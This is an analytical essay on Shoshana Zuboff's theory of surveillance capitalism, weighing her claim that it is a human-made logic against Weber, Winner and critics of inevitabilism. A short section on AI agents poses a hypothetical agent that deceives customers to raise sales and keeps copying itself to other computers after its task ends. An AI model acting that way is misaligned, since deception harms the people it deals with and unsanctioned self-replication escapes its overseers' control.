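# Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism is a human-authored logic, and whether it holds for AI agents

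## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism in outline

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order that grew up with the commercial internet. Firms in this order take human experience as free raw material, turn it into data, use the data to predict what people are likely to do, and sell these predictions to other businesses. In Zuboff's account, the firms then begin to shape behavior as well, because influencing what people do makes the predictions more reliable. She holds that people made this order, that digital technology did not bring it about by itself, and that people can therefore end it.

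Zuboff first studied the workplace. In 1981 a young paper-mill manager asked her whether everyone would end up working for a smart machine or whether there would be smart people around the machine. She recalls in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a reprint of the opening of her 2019 book, that his question led to *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), her study of how computers change work and authority. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) moved this concern from the workplace to daily life and presented surveillance capitalism as a new "logic of accumulation", the pattern by which a kind of capitalism makes profit and is driven to make more. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) sets out the full theory, with Google as its main case. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) recast it as a contest between two institutional orders, only one of which can prevail.

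Zuboff's later work depends on an idea from her 1988 book, that a computer that automates a task also produces a record of it, which older machines did not do. She coined the verb "informate" for this, and she watched managers and workers contend over who would be allowed to learn from the record. Once billions of people shop, talk and look things up through computers, the record covers most of life, and Zuboff again asks who learns from it and who decides who learns.

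In 2006 Zuboff began interviewing entrepreneurs and staff at technology companies in the United States and Britain. For several years she took the disturbing practices she found for "management oversights or failures of judgment". Then lightning struck her house, and the fire destroyed her field data. When she resumed the work in 2011, she writes, she could see that the practices belonged to a system with its own way of making money.

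The phrase "surveillance capitalism" is slightly older than Zuboff's theory. The historian Kenneth Lipartito (2021) notes in *Surveillance Capitalism* that most accounts credit it to John Bellamy Foster and Robert W. McChesney, who used it as the title of a 2014 article in *Monthly Review* about finance, the military and the digital age. Vincent Mosco also used it in a book that year.

### From search logs to the sale of predictions

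Zuboff compares Google's place in the history of surveillance capitalism to that of Ford and General Motors in the history of mass production, because people there worked out a new way of making money by trial and error. *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* (Zuboff, 2019), an excerpt from the book, begins with the by-products of search. Besides the key words of each query, Google's servers held the phrasing, the spelling, the pattern of clicks, the time a person spent on a page, and the location. At first the company stored these logs haphazardly and made no use of them. Amit Patel, a young Stanford graduate student, worked through them and concluded that they amounted to a "broad sensor of human behavior".

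Google's engineers used the logs to improve the search engine. More queries gave the engineers more to learn from, better results brought more users, and more users sent more queries. The engineers also used the logs to develop spell check, translation and voice recognition. Zuboff calls this the behavioral value reinvestment cycle, in which the company uses all the data it takes from users to improve what they get. She regards this early arrangement as fair because Google and its users needed each other about equally, and the data benefited the people who had supplied it.

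It did not make money, because the company put everything it learned back into the service and had nothing left over to sell. Charging for searches would have put off the users whose queries it needed. Google lived on licensing deals with portals such as Yahoo! and on modest revenue from advertisements tied to search words. Its advertising team had seven people. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". According to Publishers Weekly (2005), Google's total revenue for 2000 was $19.1 million.

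Then the dot-com bubble burst and Google's investors grew impatient. Zuboff's 2019 article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* dates the turn to 2001. Until then, advertisers had picked the search terms their ads would appear beside. Google now took over the matching and used its logs to work out which ads would be relevant to which users. The logs held the same kind of data as before, but this second use did nothing to improve the search engine. Zuboff calls such data *behavioral surplus*, meaning data about people's behavior beyond what a firm needs to improve the service they use. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of Zuboff's book, she traces the start of surveillance capitalism to a patent Google filed in 2003, titled "Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising".

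The firm turns the surplus into money in two further steps. It first feeds the surplus into what Zuboff calls machine intelligence to make *prediction products*, which are calculations of what a person or group will do now, soon or later. Google predicted the click-through rate, the share of people who see an advertisement and click on it. The firm then sells the predictions in what she calls *behavioral futures markets*, where businesses in effect bet on what people will do. Google used an automated auction. When Zuboff described it in 2015, an algorithm assigned advertisers to the eleven sponsored links on each page of results.

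Suppose someone searches for "knee pain" late at night, misspells it, skips three links and stays on the fourth. If Google uses these traces to improve the results for the next person with a sore knee, it has reinvested them. If it uses them to estimate whether this person would click on an advertisement for a knee brace, and lets brace makers bid for the space, it has turned them into raw material for a product it sells to advertisers.

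Zuboff describes users as the source of the firm's raw material, much as a hillside is the source of a mining company's ore. In her account, they are not customers, because the advertisers pay, and they are not workers, because they earn no wage and do not operate the machinery. She also rejects the common saying that on a free service "you are the product", because the product is the prediction.

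By Zuboff's figures, Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, an increase of 3,590 percent. Outsiders learned the scale of this growth only when the company went public that year. eWeek reported a similar 2004 revenue of $3.19 billion, with profits of $399 million, and Publishers Weekly attributed 99 percent of that year's revenue to advertising. The money gave Google a reason to collect more data, which restarted the cycle on a larger scale.

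It also gave the company a reason to keep quiet about the collecting, since users who understood the second use of their data might have refused it. For this reason Zuboff objects to the usual complaint that privacy is eroding. She understands a right to privacy as a right to decide what to disclose and what to keep secret. Google made that decision for its users without asking, then used its own privacy to hide what it had done. On this view the total amount of privacy need not have shrunk, because a few firms now hold rights that many people used to hold.

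### Two imperatives and three economies

Firms that make their money by selling predictions have to compete on the quality of those predictions, and Zuboff derives the rest of her theory from this pressure. She calls its first result the *extraction imperative*. Predictions improve with the volume of data, so each firm has to gather as much as it can. The gains from doing so are *economies of scale*. In manufacturing, this term means that each unit costs less as a factory makes more of them, but here it means that predictions become more accurate as a firm gathers more data. Zuboff uses this to explain why Google outbid its competitors to provide free Wi-Fi in Starbucks coffee shops. Customers made three billion visits a year to these shops, and each person who went online there supplied more data.

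Once every large firm has a large volume of data, volume alone is no longer enough. The *prediction imperative* is the further demand that data be good enough to make forecasts nearly certain. One way to meet it is through *economies of scope*, the gains from gathering many kinds of data. Zuboff describes firms extending their collection in two directions, from the screen to the physical world of cars, streets and kitchens, and deeper into the person, to voice, mood and personality. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa does both. Amazon opened it to outside developers and to makers of lights and appliances, agreed to put its Echo speakers in nearly 5,000 hotel rooms at the Wynn resort in Las Vegas, and arranged with home builders to install speakers in the ceilings of new houses. This gives Amazon a record of how people live and speak at home, which Zuboff expects it to turn into predictions for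 sellers of house cleaning, plumbing or restaurant delivery.

The remaining way to improve a prediction is to act on the person it concerns. Zuboff calls the resulting gains *economies of action*, and her best-known example is Pokémon Go, a mobile game from Niantic Labs, a company that began inside Google. Players walk through real streets to find imaginary creatures. Restaurants, bars and shops paid to take part, and the game led players to their doors. A forecast of how many people will visit a café is much more reliable if the forecaster can send them there.

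Zuboff grants that advertisers have always tried to influence customers. She considers it new that firms can watch the effect of each attempt, adjust the next one, and do this automatically for whole populations without their knowledge. She sorts the methods into "tuning", "herding" and conditioning. An engineer she quotes described herding as arranging the context around a behavior so that people have to change. Conditioning uses rewards, in the tradition of the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner. At this stage, she argues, a firm's power comes less from owning the means of production than from owning the "means of behavioral modification".

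In her 2022 article, Zuboff divides the history of surveillance capitalism into four stages, characterized respectively by economies of scale, learning, action and domination. Scope no longer has its own stage. Learning refers to the concentration of data, computing power and expertise in a few firms, and domination to the position those firms reach when governments depend on their infrastructure. The 2019 book presented surveillance capitalism as a threat to Apple and a source of conflict inside it, but the 2022 article counts Apple among the surveillance capitalist giants.

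### Big Other and instrumentarian power

The third element of the theory is a kind of power. Zuboff came to it through the writings of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who had listed what computers mediating every transaction make possible. In one of his examples, when a borrower stops paying a car loan, the lender can use the car's monitoring system to keep the engine from starting and to report where to collect the car. Varian presented this as a new form of contract. Zuboff called it the "un-contract" because a contract is a promise between people who might break it, and this arrangement leaves neither party anything to promise or to trust.

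In 2015 Zuboff gave the name *Big Other* to the regime these arrangements form, a networked system that records, modifies and makes money from everyday experience. She chose the name to contrast with Orwell's Big Brother, who rules from a center. She also contrasted Big Other with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every inmate, because people behave differently once they leave the prison, but nobody can leave Big Other. By 2019 she was using the term more narrowly for the apparatus of connected devices, sensors and software that records, computes and modifies behavior.

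Zuboff then named the power that works through this apparatus *instrumentarian power*. Those who hold it know and shape human behavior for their own or others' ends, through instruments and without violence or ideology. She thinks that calling the practices of Google and Facebook "digital totalitarianism", as many critics had, hinders people who want to resist them. Surveillance capitalists are running a market project and have no doctrine to teach, whereas totalitarian rulers had a political project, used terror, and wanted people to believe as well as obey. Surveillance capitalists do not care what people believe, or whether they are happy or in pain, so long as they act in ways that a firm can record and steer toward a sale. Zuboff calls this attitude "radical indifference". She still thinks instrumentarian power can dominate a society as fully as totalitarian power did.

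### AI agents and the question of authorship

In Zuboff's theory, software works toward aims that people set, even if it is too complex for its engineers to follow each step. She likens technology to a puppet and the economic logic to its master, and she traces each intervention in people's behavior to a firm that profits from it or a customer who paid for it.

AI agents may not always fit this description. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or other programs, to reach a goal with little human direction. An agent has a goal in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, if its steps keep tending toward some result and it tries other steps when something blocks the first ones. A person usually supplies the goal, for instance by asking the agent to book a flight within a budget.

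An *unchosen goal* is an aim that an AI system pursues although no developer, deployer or user set or endorsed it. This differs from pursuing a chosen goal by bad means. If a shop tells an agent to raise sales and the agent does so by deceiving customers, the shop chose the aim, though it may be appalled by the means. Suppose the agent also copies itself to other computers, and keeps doing so after the shop has ended the sales task. If nobody at the shop or at the company that built the agent wanted this, the continued copying serves an unchosen goal.

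Zuboff claims that surveillance capitalism is a logic made by people, which technology only carries out, and that talk of inevitability hides the people responsible. Like the systems in her account, an AI agent with goals that no one chose might watch people, predict what they will do and steer them, but toward an end from which perhaps no firm would gain. The question is whether her claim still holds for such agents and, where it fails, how much of her theory still applies.

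## A logic and not a technology

Zuboff distinguishes surveillance capitalism from the algorithms, sensors, platforms and machine intelligence it needs. In her 2019 article on collective action, she writes, "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." By "economic orientation" she means that people develop and use technology for an economic end, which in a capitalist society is usually profit. She compares technology to bone and muscle, and the economic logic to the soft tissue that binds them and directs their movement. In *All-seeing glass eye*, an extract from a later part of the 2019 book, she identifies the puppet as Big Other.

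Zuboff finds it easy to imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but impossible to imagine surveillance capitalism without digital technology. Computers and networks are therefore necessary for surveillance capitalism but not sufficient. No firm could record and analyze billions of searches on paper, but a firm that can do so with computers does not have to sell predictions based on them.

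### The argument in four steps

Zuboff does not number her premises, but her argument comes to this:

1. The same digital technology has different effects under different economic logics.
2. The harms of surveillance capitalism therefore belong to the logic and not to the technology.
3. The logic is an economic creation.
4. People can therefore contest it, limit it or outlaw it.

Zuboff writes in the article that digital technologies can take many forms depending on the logics that "bring them to life". In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she holds that capitalism, not technology, "assigns the price tag of subjugation and helplessness". In the interview that accompanies Naughton's review of the book in *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019), she calls surveillance capitalism "a human creation" that "lives in history, not in technological inevitability". She concludes in the article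 that democracies may outlaw it. She maintained this position in 2022, writing that the democratic order has the authority to "contradict, interrupt, and abolish" the operations on which surveillance capitalism rests.

The conclusion that people may act does not depend on the first two steps. Governments ban dangerous chemicals as well as dangerous business practices, so a legislature could act even if the harm came from the devices themselves. The first two steps matter because they identify what the legislature should act on. If Zuboff is right, a ban on trading in predictions of people's behavior would address the cause of the harm, while a ban on networked sensors would not. Much law and policy therefore depends on whether the same technology has different effects under different logics.

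### Google before and after 2001

Google is Zuboff's clearest test of the claim that surveillance capitalism is a logic and not a technology. Until 2001 Google used its search logs only to improve its search engine, and afterwards it also used them to predict clicks for advertisers. The company, its users and the kind of data it held stayed much the same, so the new purpose is the obvious explanation for the new effect. In Zuboff's terms, users had been ends in themselves and became means to other people's profit.

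Before 2001 Google had investors but hardly any income, and Zuboff says that it "wasn't yet capitalism". Her example therefore shows only that search logs could serve users alone for a few years while investors paid the bills. It leaves open whether any lasting way of funding a search engine, such as subscriptions or public money, would have left users in the same position.

The technology also changed after the turn. Zuboff told Naughton that Google later developed methods for uncovering data that users had chosen to keep private and for inferring personal information they had never provided. The phrase "the same technology" therefore fits the moment of the change better than it fits later years. Zuboff could fairly reply that the search for revenue produced the new methods, so the economic logic still came first. But in that case the logic had been built into the technology, and a new owner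 with better intentions would have inherited a system designed for extraction.

The same history complicates Zuboff's correction of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Asked about the public discovery in 2009 that Google kept search histories indefinitely, Schmidt said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff answers that search engines do not retain, "but surveillance capitalism does". She calls his remark a classic of misdirection because it presents a commercial decision as something search engines simply do.

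She is right that how long to keep a record is a decision. Nothing about searching the web obliges a company to store a query for years. But Google was already keeping logs before 2001, when by her account surveillance capitalism did not yet exist, and a search engine that learns from its users has to keep some record of them, at least for as long as the learning takes. It would be more accurate to say that Google retains the data and that people at Google decide for how long. Zuboff's version replaces one abstract subject, "search engines", with another, surveillance capitalism. Whether a logic can retain data is a question for the discussion of who the human authors are.

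### The Aware Home and the Nest thermostat

Zuboff also compares two designs for a house full of sensors. In 2000, computer scientists and engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology planned one called the Aware Home. As Zuboff describes it, sensors in the building would work with small computers worn by the occupants. The house would constantly follow their movements and could even trace their medical conditions, so the team concluded that the occupants needed "knowledge and control of the distribution of this information". The plan stored all personal information on the wearable computers and involved no outside party.

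Zuboff contrasts this with the Nest thermostat, whose maker was owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and merged with Google in 2018. The thermostat also uses motion sensors and computation to learn a household's habits, and it can draw data from cars, ovens, beds and fitness trackers. It uploads what it learns to Google's servers. The terms of service allow the company to share household data with third parties for prediction and sale. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who joined the whole system of connected products would have to review nearly a thousand contracts. A customer who refuses Nest's terms loses the updates that keep the device reliable, and Zuboff lists frozen pipes and failed smoke alarms among the possible results.

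Zuboff's contrast between the Aware Home and Nest is vivid but not controlled. The Aware Home, as she presents it, was a research plan that nobody had to sell, support for ten years or answer to shareholders for, while Nest is a mass-market product. Their engineering also differs, because the Aware Home stores its data on the occupant's body and Nest sends its data to a company.

Zuboff can fairly say that this last difference supports her, since a firm that makes its money from predictions has a reason to choose the second design and a university team had none. But part of the effect comes from the design, whoever owns it. If the two owners swapped systems, Google would receive no data from the Aware Home until its engineers rebuilt it, and Georgia Tech would receive data on every household's habits from Nest, however much it respected privacy. The two cases show that sensing a home does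 not force anyone to sell the results, but they do not show that the apparatus contributes nothing.

### What Weber wrote

Zuboff draws on the German sociologist Max Weber to argue that economics takes priority over technology. In his framing, she writes, economic action sets the objectives and technology supplies the appropriate means. She quotes his remark that the orientation of modern technology to profit-making is "one of the fundamental facts of the history of technology". From this she concludes that technologies are "always economic means, not ends in themselves", and she suggests deleting the word "technology" from our vocabularies to see how quickly capitalism's objectives become visible.

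Weber is more guarded in the original passage, from the chapter *Sociological Categories of Economic Action*. In the sentence after the one Zuboff quotes, he says that the economic orientation "has by no means stood alone" in shaping technology. He also credits impractical dreamers, otherworldly interests and fantasies of every sort, and people absorbed in artistic problems. He then returns to his main point, that economic factors have always carried the most weight.

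Weber's definitions are also broader than Zuboff's use of them. He defines technology as the means used in any action, as distinct from the action's end, so it includes techniques of prayer, lovemaking and musical performance. His example of a purely technical question is whether to make a machine part of iron or platinum when there is plenty of both. The question becomes economic once someone asks what else the platinum could be used for. The distinction is between two kinds of question that one person may ask about the same part, and it does not establish that profit-seekers direct every technology.

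So Weber supports the claim that economic aims have mostly steered modern technology, but contradicts the claim that they always do. Zuboff's argument loses little if she gives up the "always". Her own best example is an exception. She contrasts Nest with the Aware Home, which, as she describes it, engineers designed around the privacy of its residents.

### Winner's objection

Chris Hables Gray, who admires Zuboff's book, notices the weak point in her claim but does not pursue it. In *The threat of surveillance capitalism*, Gray (2019) grants that new technologies have "designed-in affordances for profit and hierarchy", meaning that their design makes some uses easy and others hard, but concludes that what matters in the end is what people do with the technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner had explained much earlier why the effects of design cannot be dismissed.

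Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, starts from a maxim that would also fit Zuboff's chapter: what matters is not technology itself but the social or economic system around it. He thinks the maxim is a useful corrective for people who write about the effects of computers without considering who built them. Taken literally, though, it implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that identifying the power holders behind a machine explains everything important about it.

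Winner's case of the mechanical tomato harvester shows what such an explanation would miss. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s on. It saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each harvester cost more than $50,000, so it made economic sense only on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the end of the 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner also describes decades of university research that favored big agricultural firms, so he does not treat the machine as the only cause. Still, its size and price contributed to the concentration, and a small grower could not have escaped their effects by having better motives.

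He then considers a stronger possibility, that some technologies bring a particular political arrangement with them. He distinguishes a technology that *requires* an arrangement from one that is only *strongly compatible* with it. The atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government, because no society can leave its use to chance. Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that it suits democratic communities, since many people can own and understand small installations.

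One of Winner's examples amounts to Zuboff's own test with the opposite result. In 1872 Friedrich Engels asked his readers to imagine that a revolution had removed the capitalists and given the cotton mills to the workers, changing the economic order completely but leaving the machines the same. Engels held that the discipline of the mill would survive, because the steam engine would still fix the hours and the pace of work. Karl Marx expected industrial technology to wear away the old hierarchy in the end, and Winner mentions Swedish assembly teams and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that people can organize such work differently. Engels may well have been wrong about the mills, but the fact that capitalists had built them would not have refuted him. Pointing out who built networked computers likewise doesn't refute the suspicion that they favor surveillance whoever owns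 them.

Winner describes a case in which a technology creates pressure for surveillance with no advertiser involved. He reports that if power companies fueled reactors with recycled plutonium, governments would fear theft by terrorists, and workers and ordinary citizens could face background checks, informers and wiretaps.

By Winner's distinction, digital technology does not *require* surveillance capitalism. Google ran for several years without it, and a team of engineers designed a sensor-filled house that excluded it. It is harder to deny that the two are strongly compatible. Zuboff quotes Larry Page, in a 2001 discussion of what Google was, saying that sensors, storage and cameras were cheap, that people would generate enormous amounts of data, and that "your whole life will be searchable". Page chose to act on this, and others might not have. But he was right about the equipment, and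 its low cost made the choice easier.

### The capacity to "informate"

Zuboff said something similar about computers long before she wrote about Google, and she traces the idea to a working paper she wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1981. She regarded informating, the production of a record alongside the work, as a property of the technology itself, and she found it in offices and mills that had nothing to do with online advertising.

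In the 2019 interview, Zuboff still tells Naughton that information technology is "always turning the world into information", and in her next answer she insists that surveillance capitalism is not technology. The two statements are consistent only if technology has some effects of its own. Computers produce this information whoever owns them. The Georgia Tech engineers assumed as much when they expected their Aware Home to generate a whole new domain of knowledge. In Zuboff's theory, the technology makes a conflict over who may learn from the information unavoidable, and the economic logic settles that conflict.

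When Zuboff denies that the networked form has any "indigenous moral content," she is attacking the hope that connection is naturally democratic, and she is surely right that it is not. It doesn't follow that the technology has no tendencies. A tool that records whatever passes through it makes watching people easier than leaving them alone, which requires someone to delete the record.

### Neutral or underdetermining

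Zuboff's second premise, which attributes the harms to the logic, draws on two different ideas about technology. A technology is *neutral* if it makes no outcome more likely than another and everything depends on the user's aims. It is *underdetermining* if it may favor some outcomes but leaves several open, so that something else must determine which one occurs. If digital technology is neutral, the logic accounts for all of the harm. If it is underdetermining, the logic accounts for the difference between a harmful use and a tolerable one.

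The puppet image and the proposal to delete the word "technology" both suggest that technology is neutral. Zuboff's own account of informating rules that out, and her evidence supports only the weaker claim that technology does not fully determine how it is used. Her argument needs no more than that. If Google could have used its logs in a less harmful way, people can object to its choice and pass laws against it, however strongly cheap storage encouraged that choice.

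The weaker idea does change what it means for harms to "belong" to the logic. Google changed its logic in 2001 while its logs stayed the same, so the logic explains the difference in that case. But technology can also make the difference, since a firm that tried to sell predictions of everyone's behavior in 1950 would have failed. Zuboff accepts this when she calls surveillance capitalism unimaginable without the digital. Causation alone therefore doesn't justify blaming the logic. A good reason to blame it is that people adopt a way of making money and can be held responsible for adopting it, while a sensor can't be held responsible for anything. This supports her conclusion better than the puppet metaphor does.

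Some harms also fall outside the logic of surveillance capitalism. Zuboff notes that the search histories Google keeps are open to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. If a legislature banned the sale of predictions but let companies go on storing the histories, police could still read them for reasons unrelated to profit. The harm of having one's searches on file is therefore not tied to surveillance capitalism in the way that the harm of being steered toward a purchase is.

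This also affects the last step of the argument, from "people made it" to "people can end it". Winner points out that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and that this freedom shrinks as money, equipment and habits build up around the early decisions. A law against behavioral futures markets would leave millions of thermostats still sending data to a company's servers. Legislators who followed Zuboff's diagnosis exactly would change only the business model, but they would do better to change the rules for the devices too.

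When a technology leaves open how it will be used, someone has to decide. In each of Zuboff's cases, people did: Page and his colleagues for the search logs, the Georgia Tech team for the Aware Home, and Google for Nest. An AI agent with a goal that no one chose would make some of those decisions itself.

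## Inevitabilism and the argument against it

In the seventh chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff uses the term *inevitabilism* for the doctrine that digital technology must develop as it does, whatever anyone chooses. The chapter is about ubiquitous computing, the project of putting connected sensors into streets, homes, cars and bodies. She heard its builders call it inevitable so often that she treats the belief as a "full-blown ideology" centered on Silicon Valley.

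### The inevitabilists and their language

Zuboff begins with Joseph Paradiso, who works on sensor networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expects the spread of sensors to bring a "revolutionary phase shift" like the arrival of the web and looks forward to a "digital omniscience". Her other main example is *The New Digital Age* (2013), by Google's Eric Schmidt and his colleague Jared Cohen, which opens "Soon everyone on Earth will be connected". When critics objected to the book, Schmidt and Cohen replied in the paperback edition that complaining about the "inevitable increase" in the technology sector's reach distracts from the real question.

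Dan Doctoroff ran Sidewalk Labs, the company through which Google's parent, Alphabet, hoped to build and manage parts of cities. He described its collaborations with sixteen cities as "inevitable", though these were ordinary business deals that a city could decline. In 2017 Doctoroff, Schmidt and the Canadian prime minister announced that Sidewalk would develop a site in Toronto. The company abandoned that project in May 2020, after long local opposition, and gave the economic uncertainty of the pandemic as its reason.

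Zuboff places such talk in a tradition of modern utopias. She cites the historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel, who found that these utopias bind past, present and future "as though fated". Her chief example is Karl Marx, who called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". Marx expected class struggle, not any particular device, to bring about the new society, so the comparison widens her definition of an inevitabilist to anyone who thinks the future is already fixed, whatever the cause.

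### What the doctrine is supposed to do

Zuboff argues that inevitabilism hides the people responsible. Describing technology as a force with its own momentum is like blaming the monster instead of Victor Frankenstein. She answers that an ankle bracelet does not monitor the prisoner, because "the criminal justice system does that".

She also holds that the doctrine discourages resistance. If nothing can stop a development, the only sensible course is to adjust to it. Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*, a report on a talk she gave at Queen's University in Canada, compares the message of today's technology companies to the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair: "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Adapts." Zuboff said in the talk that inevitability rhetoric is designed to make people "helpless and passive".

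Zuboff's treatment of Paradiso shows how this narrows the discussion. He suggests that the law could give people ownership or control of data generated near them, which they could encrypt or keep out of the network. Zuboff objects that this leaves individuals to defend themselves against a system they were never asked about. Her objection is sound, but Paradiso does propose a law. He treats the sensors as inevitable but the rules for them as undecided, a milder position than the one she attributes to the industry as a whole.

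Zuboff's interviews are the best evidence that insiders see through the rhetoric of inevitability. Between 2012 and 2015 she asked 52 data scientists and "internet of things" specialists from 19 companies why so many people call ubiquitous computing inevitable. Nearly all of them thought the talk was cover for economic aims, and every one regretted the lack of critical discussion. A marketing director told her that the business was "all push, not pull", since most consumers felt no need for the devices, and that Silicon Valley had simply decided that this would be the next big thing.

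These people had no obvious reason to criticize their own trade, so their testimony is credible. But it is better evidence of why companies use the rhetoric than of whether the public believes it. To show the effect on the public, Zuboff relies partly on a change in attitudes. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn imagined computers that would track every vehicle and listen for a raised voice, and he called the prospect a "twenty-first century nightmare". His reviewers expected people to fear and resent such systems. When Google's Hal Varian later described remotely disabling a borrower's car, the idea was treated as a convenience. The alarm clearly faded, but inevitability talk is only one possible cause. People may have grown used to the devices, or found them useful.

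### Determinism, forecasts and competition

Technological determinism is the causal theory that tools shape societies more than societies shape their tools. Someone can believe this about the past and still think that a parliament could ban the next tool before it spreads, whereas an inevitabilist denies that the ban would work. Zuboff conflates the two views when she draws on Langdon Winner, who wrote that people took the disruptions of technology as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" about other possibilities. Winner is criticizing the failure to ask, and he calls the result "drift", a build-up of consequences that nobody anticipated. Drift can happen in a society that has no doctrine of inevitability.

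A plain forecast is different again, because someone can predict that most new cars will carry cameras in ten years and still hope that a law will prove her wrong. A careful forecaster gives a probability and names the conditions it depends on. Schmidt and Cohen's opening sentence could pass for a forecast, if a rash one, but their reply to their critics goes beyond forecasting, because it moves from what will happen to what is worth discussing.

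Firms also argue that if they do not build a technology, their competitors will, and they will lose the market without having prevented anything. This may be true, but the firms are still visibly the ones choosing to build it. The argument describes what each firm can achieve alone while the others remain free to act, which suggests a rule that binds all of them as the remedy.

Zuboff presents one interviewee's account as an example of inevitabilism, but his reasoning supports the argument against it. The interviewee, a senior engineer, compared machine learning to a hammer and the new cheap sensors to a vast pile of nails. He said that whoever holds the hammer will go on striking "unless somebody makes you stop", and that the "internet of everything" was inevitable because nobody was there to make the companies stop. His prediction therefore depended on the industry having no regulator.

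Zuboff's criticism is strongest against the view that no one's choices would matter. It does not refute a forecast of what is likely to happen. The argument that competition leaves firms no choice needs a separate answer, because it depends on how free the people in a firm are.

### Agency laundering and sociotechnical blindness

Philosophers of computing have separated two things that Zuboff's account combines. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) describe a wrong they call agency laundering. A person or organization commits it by handing an action to a technology or process, thereby obscuring their own moral responsibility, and letting the arrangement keep others from demanding an account of the bad results.

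The algorithmic evaluation of schoolteachers is one of their cases. Suppose that a school district buys a program that scores teachers, dismisses a teacher with a low score, and answers her complaint by saying that the program is objective. The district chose the program and decided how much its score would count, yet the teacher is left disputing the score instead of the district's decisions. Using the software is not itself wrong. The district could use it without laundering anything if it explained the method, gave its own reasons for the dismissal and heard an appeal.

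In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2017) coined "sociotechnical blindness" for the failure to see the part people play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. They had in mind people who fear that AI will escape all control and who talk as if the systems would build, fund and install themselves. A bank customer shows the same blindness when she says that "the algorithm" refused her a loan, because she leaves out the managers who bought the model, set the cut-off and decided that no employee would review the refusals. She can make this mistake without anyone having deceived her, and she may gain nothing from it.

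Zuboff calls inevitability rhetoric a "cunning fraud", which fits laundering better than blindness. Schmidt's remark that search engines "do retain" information is a good candidate for laundering, since it hid a decision by his own company. But his listeners could press him further, so the remark may have been only an attempt at laundering.

Paradiso is a harder case for Zuboff. He is enthusiastic about his sensors and says little about politics, so he looks more like someone who has overlooked the human decisions than someone who is hiding his own. Her word "fraud" accuses too many people, because a firm that hides its decisions owes the public an account, while a sincere enthusiast needs a fuller description of who does what. The word also makes inevitabilism look easier to defeat than it is, since exposing a liar doesn't correct people who honestly believe the same thing.

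### Zuboff's own laws

Critics can turn the charge of inevitabilism against Zuboff herself. The first two of the three maxims known as "Zuboff's laws" hold that everything that can be automated will be automated, and that everything that can be informated, or turned into a record from which someone can learn, will be informated. The third holds that every digital application that can be used for surveillance and control will be used for them, whatever its original intention. If the third law appeared in Schmidt and Cohen's book, readers would take it as a clear example of inevitabilism.

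The usual source for the third law is an essay in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. *In Dialogue with The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Dufva, 2022) dates the essay to June 25, 2013, and describes it as an account of a "new social logic" of surveillance. The full law opens with a condition, "In the absence of countervailing restrictions and sanctions", and the essay's title includes the words "Be the friction", which tell readers to get in the way. On this reading, the law is a warning about what happens if nobody acts, and an inevitabilist would have no reason to include the condition.

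The reply answers the charge of fatalism, but it leaves unclear what the law claims. Georgia Tech's Aware Home could have been used for surveillance, but its designers kept the data with the occupants, although no statute required it. If only legal sanctions count as "restrictions", the Aware Home is a counterexample. If the designers' own scruples also count, the law comes close to the claim that applications are used for surveillance unless something prevents it, which nobody could dispute.

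The third law is useful as a claim about what happens by default. Good intentions at the start give users little protection, because whoever controls the system later may want something else from it. Google's search logs are an obvious example. Read this way, the law is consistent with Zuboff's view that people are responsible, but it shifts attention from the people who started a system to those who now set its aims. The condition does not qualify the first two laws, which people usually quote without any exception.

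Her later language gives critics more grounds for objection. In her 2019 article on collective action, Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalism is "not inevitable" and, three sentences later, that it is "compelled by economic imperatives". She likens it to an invasive species without natural predators. She also borrows the phrase "laws of motion" as a metaphor for the "necessary and predictable" features of industrial capitalism. The Nation's reviewer took her to show that the firms' invasions of privacy are "neither accidental nor optional", and complained that she urges people to act without saying much about how. Dufva reads the 2019 book as an apocalyptic narrative, dominated by fear of a coming bad society. A reader convinced by that narrative might well conclude that it is too late to act.

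Zuboff can answer that the compulsion holds only inside a game that legislators allowed to begin. Her history supports this, because it includes many moments when someone could have decided otherwise. Zuboff (2020) recalls a debate in 1997 at which technology executives argued that they could regulate themselves and a commissioner asked where to draw the line. "The line was never drawn", she writes. In 2022 she described surveillance capitalism as what happened when American democracy "stood down". John Myles accepts this part of her case in his largely critical review, *Shoshana Zuboff’s The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He thinks she counters technological determinism by tracing what particular people at the big technology companies intended.

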